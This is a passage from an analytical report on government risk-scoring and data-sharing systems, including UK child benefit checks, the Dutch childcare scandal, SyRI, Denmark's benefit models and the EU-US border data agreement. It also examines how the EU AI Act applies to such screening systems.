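HMRC's decision to stop payments before making enquiries, which it had carried over from the pilot, did more damage than dropping the employment check. If HMRC had kept the check, the 5,327 families would not have received a letter, but around 9,000 eligible families, about half of those left in the exercise, would still have lost their payments.

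Northern Ireland had the worst error rate. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the families (90%) eligible. But these cases made up only about one in twenty of the wrong stops across the UK. Most of the others must have come from cancelled trips, ferries, the Channel Tunnel and faulty records elsewhere, or from real absences that did not end the right to claim.

For a family with two children, the benefit is worth about £45 a week at 2026-27 rates. HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By the end of December it had cleared 12,800 families, but about 1,600 had to wait until 2026. It could not tell the auditors how long the average family went without payments, because it had not recorded this.

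### The response in Britain

HMRC reacted quickly once the press reported the story. It stopped opening cases at the end of October, apologised, set up a dedicated telephone team and gave parents four more weeks to reply. It offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, about £63 each. HMRC presented the low total as a sign that few people had suffered. The total may also be low because few people knew they could ask for compensation or thought it worth the effort.

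In November 2025 Marks wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee and apologised for the effect on some families. In response, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The National Audit Office published the findings of its investigation in June 2026. The Public Accounts Committee opened a further inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), based on that work, with evidence due in July.

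The auditors criticised how the checks were managed but supported the idea. They accepted HMRC's estimate that the first rollout saved £60 million and urged HMRC not to be deterred from trying new methods. Their view of the savings is fair, but the estimate depends on how long these claims would otherwise have continued. HMRC's original projection assumed two and a half years of future payments per case.

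The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did much less in public. It sits on the board that oversees data sharing to combat fraud. The board had recommended the wider rollout without knowing that HMRC would drop the employment check, and HMRC had no duty to tell it about changes made after the pilot. When the scandal broke, the ICO said it was in contact with HMRC. Open Rights Group told Parliament in December 2025 that the facts already showed breaches of the legal duties of fairness and accuracy, and that nothing suggested the ICO had opened a formal investigation. Marks's letter of September 2026 mentions no finding by the ICO.

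The group is right that the ICO had reason to act earlier, since the board had reviewed the agreement under which HMRC ran its pilot, and the pilot's error rate was available before the rollout. It is less clear whether HMRC broke the law. HMRC stopped thousands of payments using data that the Home Office had said could not establish residency. That looks hard to defend, but neither a court nor the ICO appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

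HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now looks at PAYE records before writing to anyone, includes ferry and rail journeys, and excludes Northern Irish claimants who left the UK through Ireland. Parents keep receiving payments for at least a month while they reply, and they need two pieces of evidence instead of four. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases and closed about 650, nearly half of them as ineligible. That share will probably rise, because in the first round HMRC cleared eligible families early and decided most of the others months later.

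Marks expects the savings to fall short of the original £350 million, and HMRC wants to make up some of the difference by looking further back for absences. It promises to leave out absences that predate the claim, but a longer period still makes it more likely that a frequent traveller's records will be missing a journey.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch case did far more harm than the British one, though software caused less of that harm than many accounts suggest. The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare allowance, mostly in advance, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. From 2013, the office in charge used a model trained on past applications to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand.

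One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality had some bearing on the claim because a foreign parent needs a right of residence, but the office could have checked that right directly instead of treating every foreigner as a higher risk. Officials had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The office should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but in 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens.

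Officials reviewed files that received a high score. The score did not stop payments, find parents guilty or set the size of a debt. Amnesty International's 2021 study of the model, *Xenophobic Machines*, noted that officials received no explanation of the score. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk is likely to keep searching until they find a problem, and childcare claims usually contain one, such as a missing signature or a small discrepancy in the fees.

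Many of the worst cases began with investigations of childminding agencies rather than with the model. In 2013 Dutch television exposed a gang that brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claim benefits and go home. Politicians demanded action, and the tax authority set up a team to investigate childminding agencies and other intermediaries. If the team suspected an agency, it could stop the allowance of every parent who used that agency. Its rule of thumb was that 80% of the people in such a group were fraudsters and 20% were innocent. In 2014 it investigated an agency in Eindhoven whose customers included many families of Turkish origin, and hundreds of parents lost their allowance before anyone had examined their individual claims.

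The recovery rules then turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Suppose a nurse in Rotterdam received €12,000 a year in benefits for three years and could not document €300 of her own contribution in each. The tax authority could demand back the whole €36,000, rather than an amount proportional to what was missing. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. If officials also classified the nurse's case as intent or gross negligence, she could not get an ordinary payment plan.

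The model's use of nationality and the disproportionate recovery rule needed different remedies. Without the nationality input, the model would have flagged fewer foreign parents, but the tax authority would still have bankrupted the parents who were flagged. A proportionate recovery rule would have limited the harm of every wrong flag, including those that came from human suspicion, but it would not have made the selection fair.

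### The blacklist and the fines

The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Staff across the organisation, rather than software, entered signs of possible fraud, including unverified tips. About 270,000 people were on the list when the authority shut it down in February 2020. People on it could face stricter checks or be refused a payment arrangement without knowing why.

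The regulator found that the list had no legal basis, that much of it was wrong or out of date, and that too many staff could see it. The authority that kept the list had waited more than a year to ask its own data protection officer for advice. It had instructed staff to judge the risk of fraud partly by a person's nationality and appearance.

In December 2021 the regulator fined the Dutch tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality in the childcare system. In April 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million for the blacklist, the regulator's highest fine until then. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so their main value was to give victims an official finding they could cite. The fines are small compared with the compensation, which starts at €30,000 for each of the more than 40,000 parents the government has recognised.

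All this took years to come out. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents in 2017. A lawyer for some of them, Eva González Pérez, kept demanding their files, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

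### SyRI: a secret model in poor neighbourhoods

A separate Dutch system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), is a better example of connecting databases. A 2014 law let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies combine their files to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education, benefits and civic integration (the language and culture requirements that apply to many immigrants).

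A group of authorities first chose an area. An intermediary organisation replaced names with codes, combined the files and ran them through a risk model. The organisation then restored the identities of only the people or addresses that matched. Analysts at the social affairs ministry examined these matches and reported those that remained after this check to the participating authorities, which could then investigate. Nobody notified the people concerned.

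Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. The government had refused to disclose the indicators or the model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. The court said, in effect, that without this information neither a judge nor a citizen could check how the system had come to flag someone.

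The court considered the risk of discrimination, though discrimination was not proved. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, where many residents were poor or had a migration background. The court saw a risk that the system linked such traits to fraud, and said that nobody could rule this out while the model stayed secret. It did not find that SyRI used nationality in its scoring. The state did not appeal the ruling. The newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that the projects had not yet exposed any fraudsters.

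### Denmark's model of foreign ties

Denmark's benefit agency, Udbetaling Danmark, pays pensions, family benefits and housing support. In November 2024 Amnesty International published *Coded Injustice*, a study of the agency's use of up to 60 models to choose cases for fraud checks. The agency can merge public data on millions of residents, including their citizenship, place of birth, family relationships and movements.

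One of the models, which Amnesty calls Model Abroad, gives priority for investigation to claimants with "medium and high-strength ties" to countries outside the European Economic Area. The reasoning is similar to HMRC's, because a person with family in Morocco is more likely than average to have moved there without saying so. But HMRC at least had a record of a particular journey, while Model Abroad can flag a Danish pensioner who has strong ties to Morocco but has not left Copenhagen for ten years.

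Amnesty concluded that the model discriminates on grounds of national origin and migration status. Citizenship and birthplace closely track ethnicity in a country where most people with non-European ties belong to ethnic minorities. The boundary between European and non-European ties also needs explaining, because a claimant can emigrate to Spain as easily as to Turkey. Checking only one group would be justified only if the two differed a good deal in undeclared moves, or in how easily the agency can verify them.

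The agency told Amnesty that it had a legal basis for collecting and merging data, and that using citizenship as a parameter was not processing sensitive personal data. European data protection law does not list citizenship among the sensitive categories, but a rule can discriminate indirectly without using a listed category, as the EU's Court of Justice said of airline passenger checks. The agency and the body that administers it, ATP, have also stressed that a person, not the model, decides each case.

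Nobody outside the agency knows how often the model is wrong. The agency gave Amnesty redacted documents on some of its systems but refused a joint audit and full access to code and data. Amnesty therefore based its finding of discrimination on the model's design, not on a count of wrongly investigated people. No court appears to have ruled on Amnesty's criticism of the model or the agency's defence of it.

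### How the cases compare

| | UK child benefit | Dutch childcare model | SyRI | Danish Model Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a person stood out | Missing return journey | Traits, including foreign nationality | Combined files in a chosen district | Ties to non-European countries |
| Evidence of error | 61% of stopped payments were wrong | No error rate for the model alone | None published, model secret | None published |
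| Who had to prove what | Parents, to get their money back | Parents, often without knowing what was missing | Investigators, while the person knew nothing of the flag | Investigators, with claimants obliged to answer |
| Who exposed it | Parents and reporters | A lawyer, the Ombudsman, MPs and reporters | Civil rights groups in court | Amnesty and reporters |
| What was foreign | The journeys | The claimant | Possibly the claimant's background | The claimant's ties |

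The British case is the only one with a usable error rate, partly because evidence could show that a flag was wrong, for example by placing a parent in Belfast in June. A score for foreignness cannot be disproved in this way, so an investigation that finds nothing wrong does not show that the score was mistaken. Fraud offices can still measure how often their investigations find a problem and compare that rate with the rate in a random sample of claimants, as HMRC's pilot came close to doing.

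The British mistakes also came to light within about ten weeks, while the Dutch ones took several years. HMRC quickly stopped thousands of payments and asked parents for their return tickets, so they could tell what it suspected. The Dutch demands for money were spread over years and came with little explanation, and many parents assumed they had made a mistake with the forms.

None of the four systems is known to have drawn on another government's database. Only the British system used border-crossing data, which one British department passed to another. In the Dutch childcare model and the Danish model, the only cross-border element was the trait they scored. SyRI combined domestic files.

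More data sharing would have corrected some of the British errors. If Ireland had passed on its arrival records, the Home Office could have seen that a family flew into Dublin after a week in Italy. But that would have given the British authorities the travel history of everyone who landed there. HMRC could often have avoided the mistake without that data, by checking its own payroll records and continuing payments until the parent replied.

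## Sharing with the United States and databases in other regions

The United States wants to check European travellers against European records. It has told the countries whose citizens can visit without a visa that they must each sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership (EBSP), which would let American border and visa officials query their national databases.

The US Visa Waiver Program allows visits of up to 90 days with an online approval called ESTA, an older American counterpart of ETIAS. All EU countries except Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania belong to the program, according to DW's *EU weighs giving US data for fewer travel restrictions* (2026). In February 2022, the US announced a new condition for the program, which a note by the Council of the EU (2025) describes as access to national biometric records for immigration screening and vetting. The US expects the partnerships providing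 this access to be working by 31 December 2026, after which its Department of Homeland Security will assess whether each country has complied.

US and European police can already compare fingerprints under agreements that the US made a condition of visa-free travel after 2007. Those agreements are for investigating serious crime. Under the partnership, police records would also help determine whether someone may visit the US as a tourist.

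### How a query would work

The EU has negotiated a framework agreement with the United States that sets common rules, and each member state would then sign its own bilateral agreement. The Commission published the negotiated text in September 2026 as an annex to its proposal to the Council, and Euractiv's *Données des voyageurs : la Commission convient d'un projet d'accord avec les États-Unis* (2026) links to it. An earlier leaked draft of 16 April, the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), sets out how a query would work, though the published text may differ in detail.

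Suppose Jonas, a 30-year-old nurse from Leipzig, applies for an ESTA. When he was 19, police fingerprinted him at a demonstration. Prosecutors dropped the case, but the police kept the record.

American officials may query German databases about Jonas if they have "reason to believe" that his visit could pose a genuine risk to public security or public order. The reason can be doubts about his passport or "risk assessments and scenarios" based on experience, trends or patterns, so a profile can trigger the search. The officials must be searching their own databases at the same time, and Jonas must have a link with Germany, which can be citizenship, a past stay or a past application to stay.

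The query contains identity details such as his name, date of birth and national ID number, or his fingerprints, or both. The German system answers almost immediately. If it finds a match, it sends a confirmation, his identity details and, where available, a photograph.

Germany must then immediately assess whether the match is related to a security risk and send any "indications of risk" to the United States. The draft lists criminal convictions, terrorist threats and immigration violations among the factors. Germany may send further details of the case only after a person has checked that the conditions for sharing are met. The draft does not expressly require a person to make the earlier assessment, although that is the assessment a border officer will receive while the traveller is at the desk.

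If the US refuses Jonas an ESTA, he cannot appeal. He can apply for a visa, which usually means a fee and an interview, and American courts hardly ever review a consular officer's refusal. If officers turn him away at the airport, he has almost no way to contest the decision, because visa-waiver travellers give up that right as a condition of the programme.

The arrangement is reciprocal. A German border guard could query American databases about a visitor from Texas, which might expose a false identity that no European record would reveal. If either side cannot share data on its own citizens, the other may withhold data on its citizens too. The bilateral agreements must also limit how many people each side can screen.

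### When a profile triggers a match

A match with a police record may seem to confirm the suspicion that prompted the query, even when the profile is worthless. Suppose a million Germans apply, an American pattern flags 20,000 of them, and German police hold some record on 4% of all applicants. If the pattern has no connection with crime, the 20,000 queries will still produce about 800 matches. Searching for the other 980,000 applicants would have produced about 39,200 matches, the same 4% rate.

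An official who sees 800 matches may wrongly conclude that the pattern works, because the official sees only the flagged people and not the unflagged people, who match at the same rate. The pattern will seem even more effective if it picks out people whom German police already stop more often. If 10% of those flagged have a record, there will be 2,000 matches, and part of the increase will reflect policing habits in Germany.

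A joint committee would review the agreement within three years and then regularly. The draft requires both sides to give the committee statistics on the number and nature of queries, the number and percentage of matches, and the speed of replies. The required statistics do not include matches with the wrong person or travellers refused because of a match. The committee could therefore learn how often queries produced a match without learning whether any refusal was justified.

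### The supervisor's opinion

The EDPS (2025) issued its opinion on 17 September 2025, before the talks formally opened, and did not ask the EU to refuse. According to CADE's *EDPS calls for strong safeguards in EU-US border data-sharing agreement*, the EDPS regarded the agreement as the first with a non-EU country for large-scale data sharing of this kind, and warned that sharing biometric data could interfere with privacy. The drafts only partly meet the EDPS's requests.

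| What the EDPS asked for | What the April draft contains |
|---|---|
| Only sharing that is strictly necessary and proportionate | A query needs a reason to suspect a genuine risk, but a risk pattern counts as a reason |
| No transfers from EU migration and asylum systems | Data come from national systems that each bilateral agreement has to name |
| Accountability | Authorities must be able to show that processing was lawful, which "may" include keeping logs |
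| Transparency | A general published notice is enough |
| Access to the courts for everyone, whatever their nationality | Each side provides remedies under its own law and decides which type |

The limit to national systems is the clearest concession, but it restricts access less than it appears to, because member states hold their own copies of much of what they send to the EU's databases, including visa files, and most also keep a national copy of SIS. The April draft does not define a national information system, so the bilateral agreements will largely determine whether the United States can access an asylum applicant's fingerprints.

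The Commission publicly answered when it presented the finished text in September 2026, saying that the safeguards were in line with EU law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026). Civil society groups had told the Council the opposite in an open letter of 20 July, published by EDRi (2026).

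A second draft, from June, changed little. Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) lists the improvements. The risk must now be "serious and genuine", the automatic reply may include a photograph only if necessary, and each side must review every year how long it keeps data. The US "strongly insists on not introducing additional limitations".

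The American negotiators also opposed a ban on transferring sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnicity, arguing that other information may reveal it indirectly. It can, since a police record of an arrest at a demonstration reveals a good deal about someone's politics. But the EU's Court of Justice has treated indirect disclosure as a reason for more care. In its 2017 opinion on an agreement to send airline booking data to Canada, it ruled out the transfer of sensitive data without a precise and particularly solid justification, and the EU had to renegotiate.

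### Outside the reach of European courts

The 2022 judgment on airline data protects a German traveller whom Germany's passenger unit flags, but it does not bind an American official who queries German records about the same traveller. The US could flag the traveller using a pattern that the German unit could not lawfully use, and German police would answer the query without knowing what the pattern was.

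The draft forbids arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination. It names sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not nationality or political opinion. The list is open, so the omission does not permit discrimination on those grounds, though Jonas would have a stronger argument if the draft named them. The draft also allows purely automated decisions, which could include refusals, wherever a party's own law authorises them and includes safeguards such as human intervention. Under the ETIAS law, by contrast, a national unit may never refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator. Biometric Update's *DHS wants more than biometrics in US-EU data sharing agreement* drew attention to this difference.

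Correcting a mistake also becomes harder. If Leipzig police delete Jonas's record, Germany should tell the Americans "where feasible", and the US then decides whether its own copy is wrong. Each side decides how long it keeps data. The EES normally keeps a visitor's file for three years, while the Department of Homeland Security keeps foreign visitors' fingerprints for up to 75 years. American officials may also use the data they receive for criminal investigations and some administrative proceedings. They need the supplying country's consent only to pass the data to another government.

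Germany's data protection authority can inspect the answers that German police send, but it cannot inspect US government offices. For oversight in the United States, the draft relies on several bodies together, including inspectors general and privacy oversight boards. In January 2025 the US president dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without the quorum it needs for most of its work. These US bodies lack the legal protection that EU supervisors have for their independence.

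People from outside the EU would be in the weakest position. If Kofi, the Ghanaian electrician, later applies for an American visa, his earlier application to the Dutch consulate would be enough of a link for the United States to send the Netherlands a query about him. The US Judicial Redress Act lets foreigners sue over some misuse of their data only if the US government has designated their country, and it has not designated Ghana.

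Governments cannot take disputes about the agreement to a court or tribunal. They can consult each other, suspend the agreement after a material breach, or terminate it, which takes almost a year. The recipient would keep data already sent, under the agreement's safeguards. According to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026), the Dutch government wants a way out of police data deals with non-EU countries if the other side's political system changes. The April draft has no such clause, so a government that distrusted its partner would have to rely on the slower routes of consultation, suspension or termination.

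### Where the talks stand

*EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the Council authorised negotiations on 16 December 2025. The chief negotiators had agreed in principle by April, and on 10 September 2026 the Commission asked the Council to sign. After signing, the Council needs the European Parliament's consent to conclude the agreement. The Parliament's 28 September briefing, *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026), still listed both approvals as outstanding.

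The April draft would let the two sides apply the agreement provisionally from the day they sign it, so the rules could take effect before Parliament votes. Data exchanges would still need the bilateral agreements. Most EU countries will probably not have a working connection by the American deadline of 31 December, and the US will have to decide whether signed agreements or ongoing negotiations count as meeting it.

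The draft notes that the US already has partnerships with certain member states, which it does not name, and commits the US to bringing those partnerships into line with the framework. The best argument for the framework is that without it, each government would bargain alone with a country that can require its citizens to apply for visas. But the framework sets only a minimum, and it expressly lets governments agree to additional kinds of sharing.

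The agreement will not apply to Denmark, which has an opt-out from this area of EU law, and will cover Ireland only if the EU later decides to include it. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein are supposed to make their own agreements. Fichter (2026) reports in *USA soll Zugriff auf EU-Polizeidatenbanken erhalten* that the US has made its demand of nearly all the countries in the programme, and that it also wants data on people from Switzerland who travel to the US.

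### The Caribbean: one watchlist, many islands

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has checked passengers jointly since 2007, many years before the EU's central router. Ten countries set up the system for that year's Cricket World Cup, when they briefly formed a single area in which visitors passed border control once. The passenger checks continued after the single area ended with the tournament.

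Airlines, ships, private pilots and yacht owners send passengers' names, birth dates, nationalities and passport details before arrival. A joint centre in Barbados, run by CARICOM's security agency IMPACS, compares these details with a regional watchlist and Interpol's records of lost and stolen documents, and alerts the country of arrival to any match. As officially described, this is data matching. The details come from passports rather than bookings, so they don't include the payment methods or travel companions that could be used to profile couriers.

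IMPACS answers to the region's security ministers, and there is no regional data protection authority. Barbados and Jamaica have data protection commissioners, but a traveller who wants to know who put her on the list may have to ask in a country she has never visited. IMPACS does not appear to publish how many hits identify the wrong person.

CARICOM citizens have a regional court. In 2011 Barbadian officers searched Shanique Myrie, a Jamaican visitor, held her overnight and sent her home. In 2013 the Caribbean Court of Justice awarded her about 77,000 Barbados dollars (about US$38,000). The court held that a member state may turn away a Community citizen as undesirable only if she poses a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, and that the state must promptly give her written reasons. The case did not involve the watchlist, but a Jamaican, unlike a Canadian tourist, could rely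 on the ruling if refused entry because of a watchlist hit.

### West Africa: building the databases first

The West African Police Information System (WAPIS) had to begin by creating databases because many police forces in the region still kept their records on paper, whereas the EU connected databases that already existed. Interpol has run the programme since 2012, with EU funding and in support of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS).

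Each country gets a national database of suspects, wanted people, criminal cases and stolen property such as vehicles. These databases are meant to connect with one another and with Interpol's. An officer in Ghana could then learn that police in Benin want the driver he has stopped. The system is for looking up records and does not score people.

The database's most likely errors come from old files. If a clerk enters an arrest from 2009 but the acquittal is in a courthouse archive, the database will show the person as a suspect. Officers in other countries would see the same incomplete record once the systems are connected. No error rates appear to be public.

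Supervision is national. A 2010 ECOWAS act requires every member state to set up an independent data protection authority, but some have been slow to do so and others have given theirs few resources. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. Their own data protection laws still apply, but the regional act no longer binds them, even though Mali and Niger were among the first countries to test the system.

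### The Five Eyes countries: fingerprints without names

The immigration services of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, countries best known as an intelligence alliance, have exchanged fingerprints since 2009, with safeguards that the European drafts lack.

Under the original protocol, each country could send each partner up to 3,000 sets of fingerprints a year, mostly from asylum applicants and other cases officials found doubtful. Each set carried a reference number but no name. The partner searched its own records and then destroyed the prints, and the two sides exchanged personal details only if there was a match. British officials publicised the case of a man who had claimed asylum as a Somali. The exchange revealed that he had travelled to the US on an Australian passport and that Australian police wanted him for rape.

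Automated queries have since replaced small batches in much of this exchange. Canada and the US began theirs under a treaty they signed in 2012, which covers nationals of third countries but excludes citizens and permanent residents of either country. The EU-US draft would cover citizens on both sides.

A fingerprint examiner could study every match at length with only a few thousand searches a year, but large numbers of automated queries make that much harder.

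The exchange only matches records, but the results go to immigration services that may also profile people. Britain, for example, was using its traffic-light tool for visa applicants while it was exchanging fingerprints. A partner's record of a refused visa can make an application look worse to an official who has already seen a red label.

No joint body supervises the exchange. Each country's privacy regulator can examine its own government's part, and several governments have published privacy assessments that explain what data they send and when they delete it. No regular public statistics cover false matches, although a government could easily count them, because after every match governments exchange details that either fit the person or do not.

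## What the EU's AI Act requires of these systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers AI, including systems that police and border authorities use. It bans a few practices and allows other uses, labelled "high-risk", if developers and users meet certain duties. Some of these duties, such as testing for bias, would fill gaps in the laws on ETIAS and visa profiling. But the high-risk duties do not yet apply, and authorities can build a screening rule in ways that the Act does not treat as AI.

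### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Four of them concern migration, asylum and border control:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- assessing the risk posed by someone who wants to enter a member state or has already entered, such as a security, irregular migration or health risk;
- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
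- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents.

The police entries include profiling people during criminal investigations. Another covers AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. It is less clear whether the benefits entry covers a model like Denmark's Model Abroad, which only chooses whom to investigate.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include the example of a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk, using nationality and similar traits, and sends some groups onto "intensive tracks". The Dutch foreign ministry's scores did almost exactly this.

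The ministry's defence that an official made every decision would not have helped it under the Act because, according to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The Act exempts AI that does only narrow or preparatory work, such as checking that an ETIAS form is complete, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

The duties also do not apply to AI that only analyses groups. Frontex could use AI to predict migration flows without meeting these duties, as long as nobody applied the results to identifiable travellers.

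Face matching, which relies on a neural network, is probably the clearest high-risk use already running in the shared databases. The EES uses it to identify people when they first register.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for national security, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act covers users based outside the EU only if the system's output is used in the EU. It therefore probably does not cover an American risk pattern that triggers a search of German police records, because American officials would use the result in the United States.

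### The duties, applied to ETIAS

If eu-LISA added an AI system to ETIAS that found risky groups and flagged applicants in them, eu-LISA would probably be the "provider", which develops the system, and Frontex and the national units would be "deployers", which use it.

The provider would have to identify risks to fundamental rights and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It might, for example, let a rule flag at most 20 people who would go home on time for every overstayer. The hypothetical rule for young restaurant workers, which flagged 24 per overstayer, would then fail. The AI Act, like the ETIAS law, sets no such number, so the provider could choose a high limit, but it would have to write the limit down.

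The provider would also have to use representative data with as few errors as possible, and to look for bias, particularly where a system's results influence its later inputs. ETIAS risks errors because border posts have failed to record some exits, and it risks this kind of bias because refusals can become evidence for the next rule. To check whether a rule that uses city of residence mostly flags one ethnic minority, the provider would need information on ethnicity, which applicants do not give. Census figures for each city might be enough, and the Act allows the use of sensitive personal data for this purpose only if other data would not work.

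The system would have to keep automatic logs so that a supervisor could later reconstruct why it flagged someone. Frontex and the national units would have to assign trained staff who could overrule it, though this does not guarantee that human review would work well in practice. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, including who will be affected, what harm could follow and what they will do if it happens. Deployers must normally tell people when they use high-risk AI to help make decisions about them. This would improve on the ETIAS rules, which do not require the public information to mention profiling.

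The EDPS supervises EU bodies under the Act and can fine them up to €1.5 million for using banned AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. National authorities supervise the national units.

### A register the public cannot see

Providers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database. Most of this database will be public, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open. Entries in that section are shorter, omitting the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment.

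The systems are kept secret because details could help people evade checks or endanger police operations. This is a good reason to hide a rule's content, but a weak reason to hide a system's existence, operator and purpose. The German government tells parliament how many passenger patterns it uses and which agencies requested them, and the checks still lead to arrests. A public entry with a system's name, operator and purpose would reveal less than Germany already does.

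National bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system if they need them for their work. Since the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, these bodies request the documents from the supervisory authority, which must respond without undue delay. This lets an equality body see an impact assessment that the register leaves out, provided it knows the system exists.

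### The ban on predicting crime

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that relies solely on profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, including to the large EU databases. It does not cover AI that helps an official assess someone's part in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to it. Police may therefore use AI to estimate whether a suspect they have detained will reoffend. According to the European Commission, a tool said to detect "criminal intent" from a traveller's gaze or speech may fall under the ban.

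The airline passenger checks are a harder case. If a trained model, not an investigator, came up with the courier pattern of late booking, cash payment and quick return, flagging a passenger who fits it would look like the banned practice when no fact connects her to a crime. Having an official review every hit would not resolve this, because "solely" in the ban describes what the prediction is based on, not who makes the final decision. If investigators had written the same pattern by hand, the software would probably not count as AI, and the ban would not apply, even though the same passengers would be flagged.

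For ETIAS, the ban matters most for security rules. Overstaying is mainly a breach of immigration law, and legislators listed the assessment of irregular migration risks as high-risk, which suggests they meant to regulate it rather than ban it. A rule that flags people as security threats because of their age and nationality is much closer to predicting crime. The Commission's draft lists security flags on travel applications as high-risk examples, without explaining why the ban would not cover them. One possible reason is that a person can threaten public order without being likely to commit a crime, but this would not exempt a rule designed to find future terrorists.

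### Is a screening rule AI?

The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain this definition but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Whether a screening rule counts as an AI system depends on how the authorities make it.

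In the simplest case, officials at the ETIAS Central Unit read reports from member states and decide to flag men aged 18 to 30 from a certain city. The software then checks each application for those traits. Such software almost certainly doesn't count as AI under the Act. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, and the guidelines give the example of software that searches a database for customers who bought a certain product last month.

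The line between fixed rules and AI is blurred, however, because the guidelines count expert systems as AI, and these also work from knowledge that people have written down. An early medical program that drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms is one example. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers on the February 2025 draft, criticised the examples for lacking an obvious underlying logic. The July version still places fixed rules outside the definition and expert systems inside it. A rule based on three traits should be safely outside, but a program that reasons through hundreds of connected rules might not be.

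Rules that come from statistics are harder to classify. Software that an analyst uses to produce a table of overstay rates by nationality is not AI, because it only describes the data. The guidelines compare this kind of tool to a sales dashboard that shows totals but does not recommend which products to promote. Software that searches 48,000 groups of travellers and recommends which ones to flag does more than describe the data. The guidelines list clustering, which looks for groups, and association rule learning, which looks for traits that often occur together, as machine learning techniques.

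An agency that wanted to avoid the Act could still find some support in the guidelines. They exclude "simple prediction systems", such as one that forecasts a shop's daily sales from past averages. A rule that flags young waiters from one country because 4% of such visitors overstayed in the past is close to a prediction from an average. The guidelines also exclude some systems connected with logistic regression, a common method for calculating risk scores. That passage is about improving established optimisation methods, not judging people, but its wording is loose enough for an agency to cite.

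The 2026 draft on high-risk systems gives an example that resembles ETIAS, in which AI finds groups with high overstay rates and ordinary software then flags the travellers who belong to them. Neither part would be high-risk alone, but the European Commission would treat them together as one high-risk system, so that nobody can avoid the duties by splitting a system.

ETIAS differs from this example because officials at the Commission and the Central Unit stand between the two parts. Frontex could argue that this makes the rule a human one. That argument would be convincing if officials used the software's suggestion only as a lead and tested it against other evidence. If they copied it into a rule unchanged, people alone would not have defined the rule, and the Act should apply. The same draft also describes an AI system that flags travel applicants using "certain trends and screening rules".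 This nearly describes ETIAS, but the example assumes that the system is AI, which is the point in dispute.

A model that keeps learning from new travellers is clearly AI under the Act. So is a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because the Act's definition does not require a system to learn after launch. For airline passengers, though, the EU's Court of Justice has already ruled out models that change their own criteria without human review.

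Authorities could therefore avoid the Act by writing their rules by hand. A traveller or a judge can understand a handwritten rule more easily, but it may be just as inaccurate or discriminatory as one that software found. The Act also doesn't cover many of the wrong flags that have already harmed people, because they don't involve AI. The EES flagged Jojo Moyes by counting days, and Rafael's entry ban would appear through an ordinary database search.

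### What the Digital Omnibus changed

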